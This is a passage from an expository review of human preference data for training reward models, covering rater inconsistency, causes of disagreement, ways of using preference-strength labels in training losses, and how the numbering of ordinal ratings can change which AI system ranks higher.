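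| Median rater's share of such pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Neither dataset had planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings, then compared the scores the same person had given. This makes the percentages hard to interpret.

### Testing the PRISM figures

The published rates for PRISM conflict. In the main analysis, 19.9% of similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, but an appendix gives 54.9%, based on 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The average gap of 23.7 points fits the higher rate better. At the lower rate, the pairs at least 15 points apart would have to differ by about 60 points on average, even if all the others fell just short of 15.

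But a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that people were inconsistent. Of the 136 pairs with large gaps in the main analysis, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. Where the answers differed, people may have been right to score them differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question.

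These cases show that people sometimes give identical text very different scores, but not how often they do. The researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so 57% is the share of non-attitudes among inconsistent judgments, not among all judgments.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, and then found that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

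The way Kirk and colleagues collected the scores suggests another explanation. At the start of a conversation, participants scored answers from up to four models. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, and participants scored two of its answers at each turn. They never saw the numbers, which was meant to stop them from anchoring on earlier scores, but they could still compare the answers. A participant might give a plain greeting 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to three error messages. The same model can also give two identical answers, especially when the user has only said hello, so some of the apparent repeats may have been copies that the participant scored together.

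Earlier turns could also affect scores. One person gave the same reply to a thank-you message 100 in one conversation and 50 in another. The reply offered further help with investing, and the person may have liked the preceding advice better in one conversation than in the other. A proper repeat would show the same reply after the same conversation and beside the same alternatives.

### Testing the PluriHarms figures

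Everyone in PluriHarms rated each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of different prompts. The 673 observations came from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs, so many of the large gaps counted in the headline figure of 35.7% could reflect real differences in harm.

The other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, are a better test. Here, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. The results varied considerably between pairs:

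| Pair | Average ratings | Raters with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0, which is hard to defend. But the averages also differ by 15 points, so raters as a group saw one request as worse, and they may have been right. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept no more than two versions of each. If the reactor requests were two versions of one original, Li and colleagues intended one to be more harmful than the other.

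The security requests are better evidence of individual inconsistency, because large gaps in both directions cancelled out in the averages, but we can't tell whether the wording caused the gaps. Some people might give the same prompt scores more than 30 points apart on different occasions. An experimenter could test this by giving half of the raters an identical prompt the second time and the other half a reworded one. If the gaps were equally large in both groups, rewording would not be the cause.

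Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This filter did not use repeated or similar prompts. For each rater, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of that rater's ratings}}$$

where a theme is a type of harm, such as harm to children or loss of privacy. A low ratio means that the rater gave similar scores to all the prompts on a theme. That could reflect a stable opinion, but a careful rater might give 10 to a harmless question about privacy and 80 to a request for someone's medical records. Since Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, a wide spread of ratings within a theme may be a good sign.

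Raters with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. But without repeated ratings, this difference doesn't show that the stricter group was more stable, let alone more accurate.

The 18.6% figure is also puzzling. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether the majority gave it a harm rating above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from those with low ratios changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from those with high ratios changed it for 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of the two, 28 prompts, comes to about 18.6%, so filtering out the high-ratio raters changes about one verdict in nine rather than one in five.

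Some verdicts would change with any smaller group of raters, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. Comparing the results with those from random groups of the same size would show how much the ratio adds. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Stable but not shared

A smaller study did include planned repeats, and its raters were much steadier. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate the similarity of two AI answers from 1 to 5. Each pair got a rating for overall similarity and, a day later, separate ratings for meaning and form. In each round, every rater saw three pairs again, in reverse order and after at least 12 other items. Three people rated each of the main pairs, so Qiu and colleagues could also compare raters with one another:

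| | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater gave exactly the same rating | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Same rater stayed within one point | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Two raters were within one point of each other | 78.1% | 81.5% | 84.1% |
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raters repeated their own ratings exactly most often when judging meaning, but they also agreed with each other least on it. They seem to have had fairly settled but different ideas of when two answers mean the same thing.

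This shows that people can judge AI answers consistently, although the conditions were favourable. The repeats came within the same session, so some raters may have remembered their answers. No rating changed by more than one point, but with only 24 repeats of each kind, the true rate of larger changes could still be as high as about 12%. Even a one-point change, a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5, could reverse a close preference. Judging similarity is also a different task from judging which answer is better, so these results can't outweigh the less stable preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

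### Why raters disagree

Raters who judge the same pair of AI answers often disagree for understandable reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets with several judgments per pair. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counts a one-point difference between scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

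Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. They then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
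|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server", where one answer described itself and the other displayed a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
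| Errors | A poor method for solving a mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | Different levels of detail about the physics of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Way of refusing | Two different objections to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. That is plausible, but each rater judged a pair only once, and some might have answered differently the next day. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. A difference in length is easy to notice, but it may also be common in pairs on which everyone agrees, so it may not explain the disagreement. Repeated judgments would be a better test. Someone who chooses the short answer about necklaces both times, and short answers to other questions too, probably prefers brevity.

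Some stable disagreements come from the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters could be consistent, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer would have to ask raters what they thought the word meant, and could then rewrite the instructions. This would take less work than training a separate model for each rater.

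Knowing raters' backgrounds may not help much in predicting their ratings. In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. So a developer who wants to know how a particular rater differs from the rest needs that person's ratings, and can't rely on their age or education.

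Collecting several judgments for every pair would be too expensive, so it would help to predict which pairs will divide people. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify diverging pairs in MultiPref by looking for small score differences from an ordinary reward model, and did slightly worse than chance. They did better with a reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each answer. It ranked a diverging pair above an agreed one 61.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. This signal is weak, but it could help a developer decide which pairs to send to extra raters.

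### Does a stronger label mean more agreement?

The direct test of label calibration is to plot each stated strength against the share of other raters who choose the same winner. If the labels are well calibrated, other raters should agree on the winner more often when the label is "much better" than when it is "slightly better". The closest published evidence is a chart by Zhang and colleagues showing how often each combination of labels occurs when two people judge the same pair. They used the chart to describe disagreement and did not plot a calibration curve, but others could plot one from the individual judgments they released.

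Suppose four raters answer "A much better", "A slightly better", "tie" and "B slightly better". For the "much better" label, one of the other three raters agrees that A is better, one calls a tie and one prefers B. The two "slightly better" labels give six comparisons with other raters, of which one agrees on the winner, two are ties and three favor the opposite response. Adding up these counts over thousands of response pairs gives a confirmation rate for each strength, with ties and reversals kept separate.

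HelpSteer2 is less suitable than MultiPref for this test, because its raters never stated the strength of a preference. Someone who gives one answer a 5 and another a 3 may not consider the first "much better". In either dataset, the analyst should also check the curve for each rater who gave enough labels. A few people who say "much better" about everything could flatten the overall curve even if everyone else uses the labels carefully.

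The published totals already show that raters can disagree even when their preferences are strong. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred A and at least one significantly preferred B. These pairs make up more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and more than half of those in HelpSteer2.

A developer who also repeats some pairs can draw a second curve that shows how often the same rater confirms a judgment of each strength. The results from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are two rough points on such a curve. If both curves rise, "much better" is evidence of a difference that other people will notice. If only the same-rater curve rises, the label shows how firmly one person holds a view. That could help personalise a model for that user, but it would be a poor reason to give the label extra weight in a model that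 serves everyone.

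## Turning graded judgments into training labels

Once raters have said how much better one answer is than another, the developer has to decide whether and how to use that information to train the reward model. Lambert writes that the most common practice is still to discard it and keep only which answer was preferred. Researchers have proposed several ways to use it, but they are based on different ideas of what "significantly better" means, and the gains on real data have mostly been small.

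### Four ways to use a strength label

Suppose a rater says that the answer recommending cold water for the wine-stained jumper is significantly better than the one recommending bleach. The reward model currently scores the cold-water answer 1 point higher. Training calculates a loss, a number that is larger when the scores fit the label badly, and adjusts the scores to reduce it. If $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is

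$$L = -\log \sigma(d), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $\sigma(d)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. When $d$ is 1, the loss is 0.31. The loss would be the same if the rater had said "slightly better".

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, adds a margin $m$ that grows with the stated strength:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

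Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the loss for the jumper pair is 2.13. Without a margin, the loss would be that high if the bleach answer were ahead by 2 points.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by a weight $w$ instead:

$$L = -w \log \sigma(d)$$

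The weights are 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". A weight of 3 gives a loss of 0.94 and has the same effect as including the pair three times.

Apple's 2024 report on its language models uses a soft label, which replaces the certain win with a probability $p$:

$$L = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four strengths of preference. The loss formula counts a soft label of 0.95 as 95% of a vote for cold water and 5% of a vote for bleach, which gives a loss of 0.36.

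Someone has to choose the numbers for all three of these methods. Afsharrad and colleagues let training learn them from the data, as thresholds at which raters move from one label to the next. This extends the Thurstone model's single threshold for ties to several levels. If "better" covers score differences between $t_1$ and $t_2$, the loss for that label is

$$L = -\log\left[\sigma(t_2 - d) - \sigma(t_1 - d)\right]$$

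The label "significantly better" has no upper threshold, so its loss is $-\log \sigma(d - t)$, where $t$ is the top threshold. This is the margin loss with $t$ as the margin, and a top threshold of 3 also gives a loss of 2.13.

These losses are hard to compare by size because training responds to how quickly a loss changes as the scores change, so the table also shows how fast each loss falls as the gap widens. A negative number means that training would narrow the gap.

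| Method | Loss when $d$ is 1 | Push to widen the gap when $d$ is 1 | Push when $d$ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Weight of 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Top threshold of 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

When the cold-water answer leads by 1 point, the margin loss pushes the scores apart more than three times as hard as the plain loss. The soft label pushes slightly less hard than the plain loss, even though the rater expressed a strong preference. When the lead is 4 points, the soft label narrows it, because a 4-point lead implies a probability of 98%, which is higher than the label. Learned thresholds can also narrow a gap, except at the top level. For example, if "better" covers differences from 1.5 to 3, training moves the difference toward the midpoint, 2.25.

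### Probability or distance?

A soft label treats strength as a probability, while a margin treats it as a distance between two scores. The Bradley-Terry model converts a probability into a distance with the formula $d = \log\left(p/(1-p)\right)$:

| Stated strength | Soft label | Equivalent distance | Llama 2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 3 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 2 |
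| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0 |

The last two columns are similar, but training with a soft label moves the distance between the scores toward the value in the table, while training with a margin pushes it past that value.

The methods also disagree when raters do. Suppose one rater calls answer A significantly better and three raters call answer B slightly better. If the reward model learned only from these four labels, it would settle on these scores:

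| Method | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | −0.29 |
| Soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Plain | −1.10 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | −1.71 |

With weights, one strong vote for A cancels three slight votes for B, but with margins the strong vote has less influence than it does under the plain loss. Each slight vote's margin increases the lead that B needs, and the gradient from any single label can never exceed 1, however large its margin. A developer who adds margins to make strong opinions count for more could therefore get the opposite result on contested pairs.

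The right method depends partly on what raters mean by their grades. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the correct one, but few people will call it much better, so the probability that a rater prefers it is high even though the perceived difference in quality is small. If half of the raters love a sarcastic answer and the other half hate it, that probability is 50% even though every rater has a strong preference.

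Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, favour the probability reading and suggest building it into the instructions, for example by telling raters to use a particular label when about 75% of the population would prefer one answer. Their theory assumes that such labels are right on average, so if 70% of people would prefer A, the labels should average 0.7.

One-bit votes from a representative group would also average 0.7, so with unlimited data both kinds of label lead to the same score difference, 0.85. But the developer may need fewer graded labels than votes. Suppose that 80% of raters give a label of 0.75 and the rest give 0.5. These labels average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while one-bit votes have a standard deviation of 0.46. In this ideal case, one graded label is as informative as 21 votes.

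But raters then have to guess what other people prefer. If their guesses average 0.8 when the true figure is 0.7, the score difference will approach 1.39 instead of 0.85, and collecting more labels won't correct the error. One-bit votes avoid this problem because each rater reports only their own choice.

A developer can check whether the chosen probabilities are realistic. In *Llama 2*, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with the rater on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta also found that raters agreed with one another more often when the answers were more distinct. So the stated strengths do indicate how predictable a choice is. The percentages are well below the chosen probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, but partly because the reward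 model makes mistakes. It would be better to base soft labels on how often raters confirm their own or each other's labels.

### Do margins and weights help?

In Meta's tests, the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs with a clear winner. It also split the reward model's scores into two clumps, one high and one low, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Meta warned that this could cause trouble during reinforcement learning, because some algorithms are sensitive to how the rewards are distributed. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished with scale.

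Wang and colleagues compared margins and weights, and tested whether ratings or comparisons make better training data. The same raters first scored each answer on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say neither answer was valid. Three to five raters judged most pairs.

The researchers took the three most similar judgments for each pair and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three judgments were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Most of that increase comes from removing the disagreements, so it doesn't show that the raters were reliable. The reward models also weren't trained on the most contested pairs.

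Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

| Training data | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Plain | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Plain | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Margin | 93.0 |
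| Ratings, then preferences | Weight | 93.7 |

Ratings and weighted preferences did about equally well. Their scores differed by 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of about half a point per score on a test of this size. Weighting beat the plain loss by 1.2 points, which is more promising, but each method has only one score, so another training run could change that lead. The margin did not improve the score when the model started from scratch.

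Combining the ratings with the comparisons gave the best result, probably because the comparisons recorded differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases.

The advantage of strength labels nearly disappeared in the finished language models. Wang and colleagues trained three models with direct preference optimisation, using the plain, margin and weighted losses. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. Switching to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with the best reward model made a far larger difference, raising the score to 85.0.

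### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels all depend on arbitrary numbers. They made 12 comparisons between their thresholds and these methods, across two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. In the symmetric version of their method, "A much better" and "B much better" correspond to equal distances in opposite directions.

Symmetric thresholds had the best average score in seven of the 12 comparisons. Across all 12, they led weights by 1.8 percentage points, margins by 2.0 and soft labels by 4.3. But they came joint last in one comparison, and the other two threshold methods in the paper did worse on average than both margins and weights. So the results favour symmetric thresholds but don't show that learned thresholds are generally better.

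All the experiments used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. The main comparisons also leave out the plain loss, which ignores strength, so they show which way of using strength did best but not whether using it helps.

The paper compares the plain loss with symmetric thresholds in a separate analysis of errors on RewardBench. The plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the threshold model 282, which is 35% fewer. The average size of an error (the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's) fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the threshold model's remaining errors are mostly close calls.

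That conclusion doesn't follow from the sizes alone, because the two models' scores are in different units. Multiplying all of a model's scores by eight would leave every ranking unchanged but make every error eight times as large. The threshold method includes a penalty that keeps thresholds, and therefore scores, from growing without limit, while scores under the plain loss can spread widely because it has no such penalty. One model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

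Afsharrad and colleagues compare the raw score differences. A fairer comparison would divide each error by the typical gap between two answers' scores in the same model. If the plain model's typical gap were also about eight times as large, its errors would be no worse in relative terms. The reduction in the number of errors is better evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

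The threshold model can also predict the strength of a preference. On validation data from the HelpSteer3 dataset, it predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the test set from HelpSteer2, those figures were only 29.7% and 72.5%.

In the HelpSteer2 preferences that Wang and colleagues describe, about 22% of pairs average out to a tie and another 33% to a slight preference. If the test set has a similar mix, calling every pair a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The model does better than that, but by much less than a reader might expect from the headline figures.

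Afsharrad and colleagues also took models trained with the other losses and added thresholds afterwards. The best of these came within one level only 48.7% of the time, worse than always guessing a tie. The researchers take this as evidence that the thresholds and scores have to be learned together. But they fitted the added thresholds to pairs that the reward models had been trained on, where the score gaps may be unusually large, so fitting them to new pairs would be a fairer test.

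### Does the exact strength matter?

In the paper's most revealing experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label up or down one level at random. "Better" might become "much better" or "slightly better", and "slightly better" might become a tie, but no label changed from one winner to the other. With the altered labels, the average score rose from 84.3% to 84.6% on RewardBench and fell from 65.4% to 64.7% on RM-Bench.

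The researchers say the learned thresholds absorb systematic errors by raters. But the shifts went in both directions at random, so there was no consistent error to absorb. A simpler explanation is that the exact level adds little to a model's ability to pick the winner, which is all these benchmarks measure.

The experiment doesn't show that strength is worthless, because the damaged labels kept some of it. "Much better" could become "better" but never a tie. The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The RewardBench score fell to 80.8% with 75% of the labels damaged, but was highest with all of them damaged. If accuracy can vary by almost 4 points without any clear relation to label quality, an average lead of 2 points over margins is weak evidence.

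A sharper test would keep the winner of each pair and assign the preference strengths at random. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *ResponseRank* with MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judge each pair. Their method compares pairs judged by the same rater, and trains the reward model to put a larger score gap between the answers when that rater stated a stronger preference. It assigns no number to "much better" and never compares one rater's "much better" with another's, so it avoids the problem of raters having different thresholds.

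The researchers trained each version 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. Stated strengths did better than random ones but beat the plain loss by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that stated strengths are noisy, and that the method could use only groups of pairs in which a rater had given different strengths. The time raters took to decide was even less useful, perhaps because they also had to explain their choices.

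Agreement between the four raters worked much better. When the researchers trained the model to give larger gaps to pairs on which more raters agreed, its score rose by 3.0 points. It also matched the performance of the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs. This wouldn't save money for a developer who normally collects one vote per pair, because measuring agreement takes several. But the result suggests that, when several votes are already available, the share of raters who agree is a better guide to the strength of a preference than each rater's own judgment of it.

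*ResponseRank* also includes a measure that would help with the problem of units. It correlates the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between items, so multiplying all the scores by eight doesn't change it. True gaps are known only in simulations, so a developer working with real answers would need a substitute.

### Contested pairs

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to use annotator agreement without collecting more human votes. They argued that a reward model trained on one person's choice per pair becomes too confident about questions of taste. In their example, an ordinary reward model gives "Fall" an 85% chance of beating "Summer" as the answer to "What's the best season of the year?"

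Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs from six datasets. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with a single correct answer, but only 0.57 for questions with several.

To estimate how contested each training pair was, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3 70B, vote on it ten times. They turned the votes into a margin between 0 and 1:

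$$m = \frac{|\text{votes for A} - 5|}{5}$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and a 5–5 vote gives 0. After training with these margins, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for questions with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for questions with only one.

The improvement is small for a test with 106 questions of the first kind. The 95% confidence interval for the original correlation is about 0.43 to 0.69, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than this interval implies because both models were tested on the same questions. The target is also uncertain, since three people's guesses about ten others may not match what a larger group would choose.

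A margin represents disagreement only indirectly. When the votes split 5–5, the margin is zero, but the ordinary loss still pushes up the recorded winner's score. A soft label of 0.5 would directly train the model to score both answers equally. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had already combined soft labels with margins, using preference strengths that the researchers calculated instead of asking raters. The combination was particularly effective for strong preferences.

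Padmakumar and colleagues recognised that several human votes per pair would be better than synthetic ones, but thought it too expensive to relabel existing datasets. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset that already had four votes per pair. Their larger gain supports the general idea, although they used a different loss and tested whether the scores picked the correct winner, not how well they matched a divided population.

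### Trade-offs between prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the strongest argument for collecting numerical strengths. They point out that a language model often improves on some prompts while getting worse on others. In one of their training runs, the loss on 27% of validation examples was higher than at the start, even though the average loss had fallen. Someone has to decide which improvements outweigh which declines, and comparisons between two answers to the same prompt don't contain that information.

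Their proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts, say one about a dangerous drug combination and one about the jumper. Model 1 gives the better answer about drugs, and Model 2 gives the better answer about the jumper. Two developers could agree on which answer is better for each prompt but still prefer different models overall. One cares more about the drug question and prefers Model 1, while the other runs a laundry service, cares more about the jumper, and prefers Model 2. Their raters would produce exactly the same labels. A training method that uses only labels of this kind, however many there are, will select the same model for both developers, so the result will be wrong for one of them.

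In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) similarly argue that a developer who relies on comparisons may be unable to find a nearly optimal model, even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free.

A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that the noise in people's choices reveals how strong their preferences are. If 95% of people prefer the same answer in one pair and only 60% do in another, the gap between the answers is probably larger in the first pair. Whitfill and Slocum answer that almost everyone would choose to fix either a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the percentages would be similar although the stakes are not. They add that most datasets have only one vote per pair, which gives no percentage. Both points are sound, although a reward model can partly make up for single votes by pooling similar pairs.

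Their statistical evidence against Bradley-Terry is weaker. They asked raters how much they would pay for each improvement and found that the amounts didn't follow the logistic curve that they say the model requires. But the model applies the logistic curve to the noise in repeated judgments of the same pair. It doesn't predict how improvements vary in size across thousands of different pairs.

The proof rules out methods that only compare answers to the same prompt, but developers could also ask raters which of two improvements matters more, such as safer advice about drugs or better advice about the jumper. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the relative sizes of all the gaps. Developers can also set priorities themselves. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and used the safety score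 whenever the prompt was tagged as risky or the answer scored low on safety.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Earlier researchers had avoided numerical feedback because they expected it to be noisy, inconsistent between people and tiring to give. Five raters gave amounts for over 25,000 cases and reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing an answer. The researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable. One rater gave a value of 6.34 to replacing "#NAME?", an error message, with a proper answer about data structures. Replacing one acceptable explanation of "nuclear family" with another received only 0.13.

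Three experiments tested whether training on these amounts helps:

- **Choosing between two small models.** The models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which they preferred overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary labels. The whole difference came from 48 cases in which the two methods disagreed. The raters who set the prices also chose the overall winner, so the result shows that their judgments were consistent with each other, but not that other people would share them.
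- **Training on simulated prices.** An existing reward model supplied exact strengths and also judged the results. Training on strengths led to 50% higher average reward than training on winners alone. Real raters can't provide strengths this accurate, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.
- **Training on real prices.** The two methods favoured the answer that raters preferred about equally often, 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% without. When the researchers gave more weight to expensive improvements, prices led by 56.7% to 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, prices did worse, by 55.6% to 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

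The last experiment fits the theory, since the model trained on prices lost some style in exchange for more important improvements. But both models favoured the preferred answer only slightly more often than chance, and the gain on Arena-Hard was 2.1 percentage points, which the paper describes as almost 55% more wins.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that the model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than the model trained on ordinary preference labels. This comparison has the same problem with units as the error sizes in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, because training on ordinary preference labels doesn't put a model's scores in units of money. A correlation between predicted and stated prices would be more informative.

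Using prices also assumes that an improvement worth $5 matters five times as much as one worth $1, but people may not use the numbers that way when no money changes hands. Linguists faced the same question with magnitude estimation. A developer could test the assumption by checking whether the amounts add up. Someone who would pay $2 to replace a bad answer with a fair one, and $3 to replace the fair answer with a good one, should offer about $5 to replace the bad answer with the good one. Magnitude estimates of sentences failed a comparable test, and a few hundred judgments would be enough to find out whether prices pass.

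## Using graded ratings to compare AI systems

To compare two AI systems, a developer can have raters score single answers from each and see which system has the higher average. But averaging requires the developer to assign a number to each rating category, and the choice of numbers can change which system scores higher.

Suppose raters call each answer 1 (unusable), 2 (poor), 3 (acceptable), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). Half of System X's answers get a 1 and half get a 5. System Y gets a 3 for 80% of its answers and a 4 for the other 20%. Y has the higher average, 3.2 to 3.0.

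If the developer had recorded "excellent" as 8, X would lead 4.5 to 3.2, even though the categories would be in the same order and no rater would have answered differently. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that ordered categories could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. With those numbers, X would lead 21 to 8.8.

### Three ways to report the same ratings

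Looking at the share of answers that reach each rating explains the reversal:

| Rating | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 50% | 100% |
| 3 or higher | 50% | 100% |
| 4 or higher | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% |

If $c_k$ is the number for category $k$, and $S_k$ is the share of answers rated $k$ or higher, the average is

$$\text{mean} = c_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} (c_k - c_{k-1})\, S_k$$

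The average is the lowest score plus, for each of the four higher categories, the share of answers that reach it multiplied by the size of the step up to it. With the usual scores of 1 to 5, every step is 1, and Y's average is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.2. Changing the top score from 5 to 8 makes the last step 4, which raises only X's average because only X has excellent answers.

If one system has the larger share in every row, it will have the higher average under any numbering that gives better categories higher numbers, so the developer can safely rank the systems by their averages. X and Y each lead in two rows, so their ranking depends on how much better an excellent answer is than a good one, which the ratings don't measure.

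| Report | System X | System Y | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.2 | Depends on the numbers given to the categories |
| Share rated 3 or higher | 50% | 100% | Ignores the difference between acceptable and excellent |
| Share rated 4 or higher | 50% | 20% | Ignores the difference between acceptable and unusable |
| Full distribution | 50% 1s, 50% 5s | 80% 3s, 20% 4s | Doesn't produce a ranking by itself |

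The share of ratings above a cut-off is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the ratings, but the developer has to choose the cut-off. A hospital that wants to send answers straight to patients would look at the share rated 3 or higher and choose Y. Someone writing advertising slogans can ask for five and use the best one. If the ratings of the five are independent, X will produce at least one excellent slogan 97% of the time, and Y never will. The developer should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, because that choice can determine which system scores higher.

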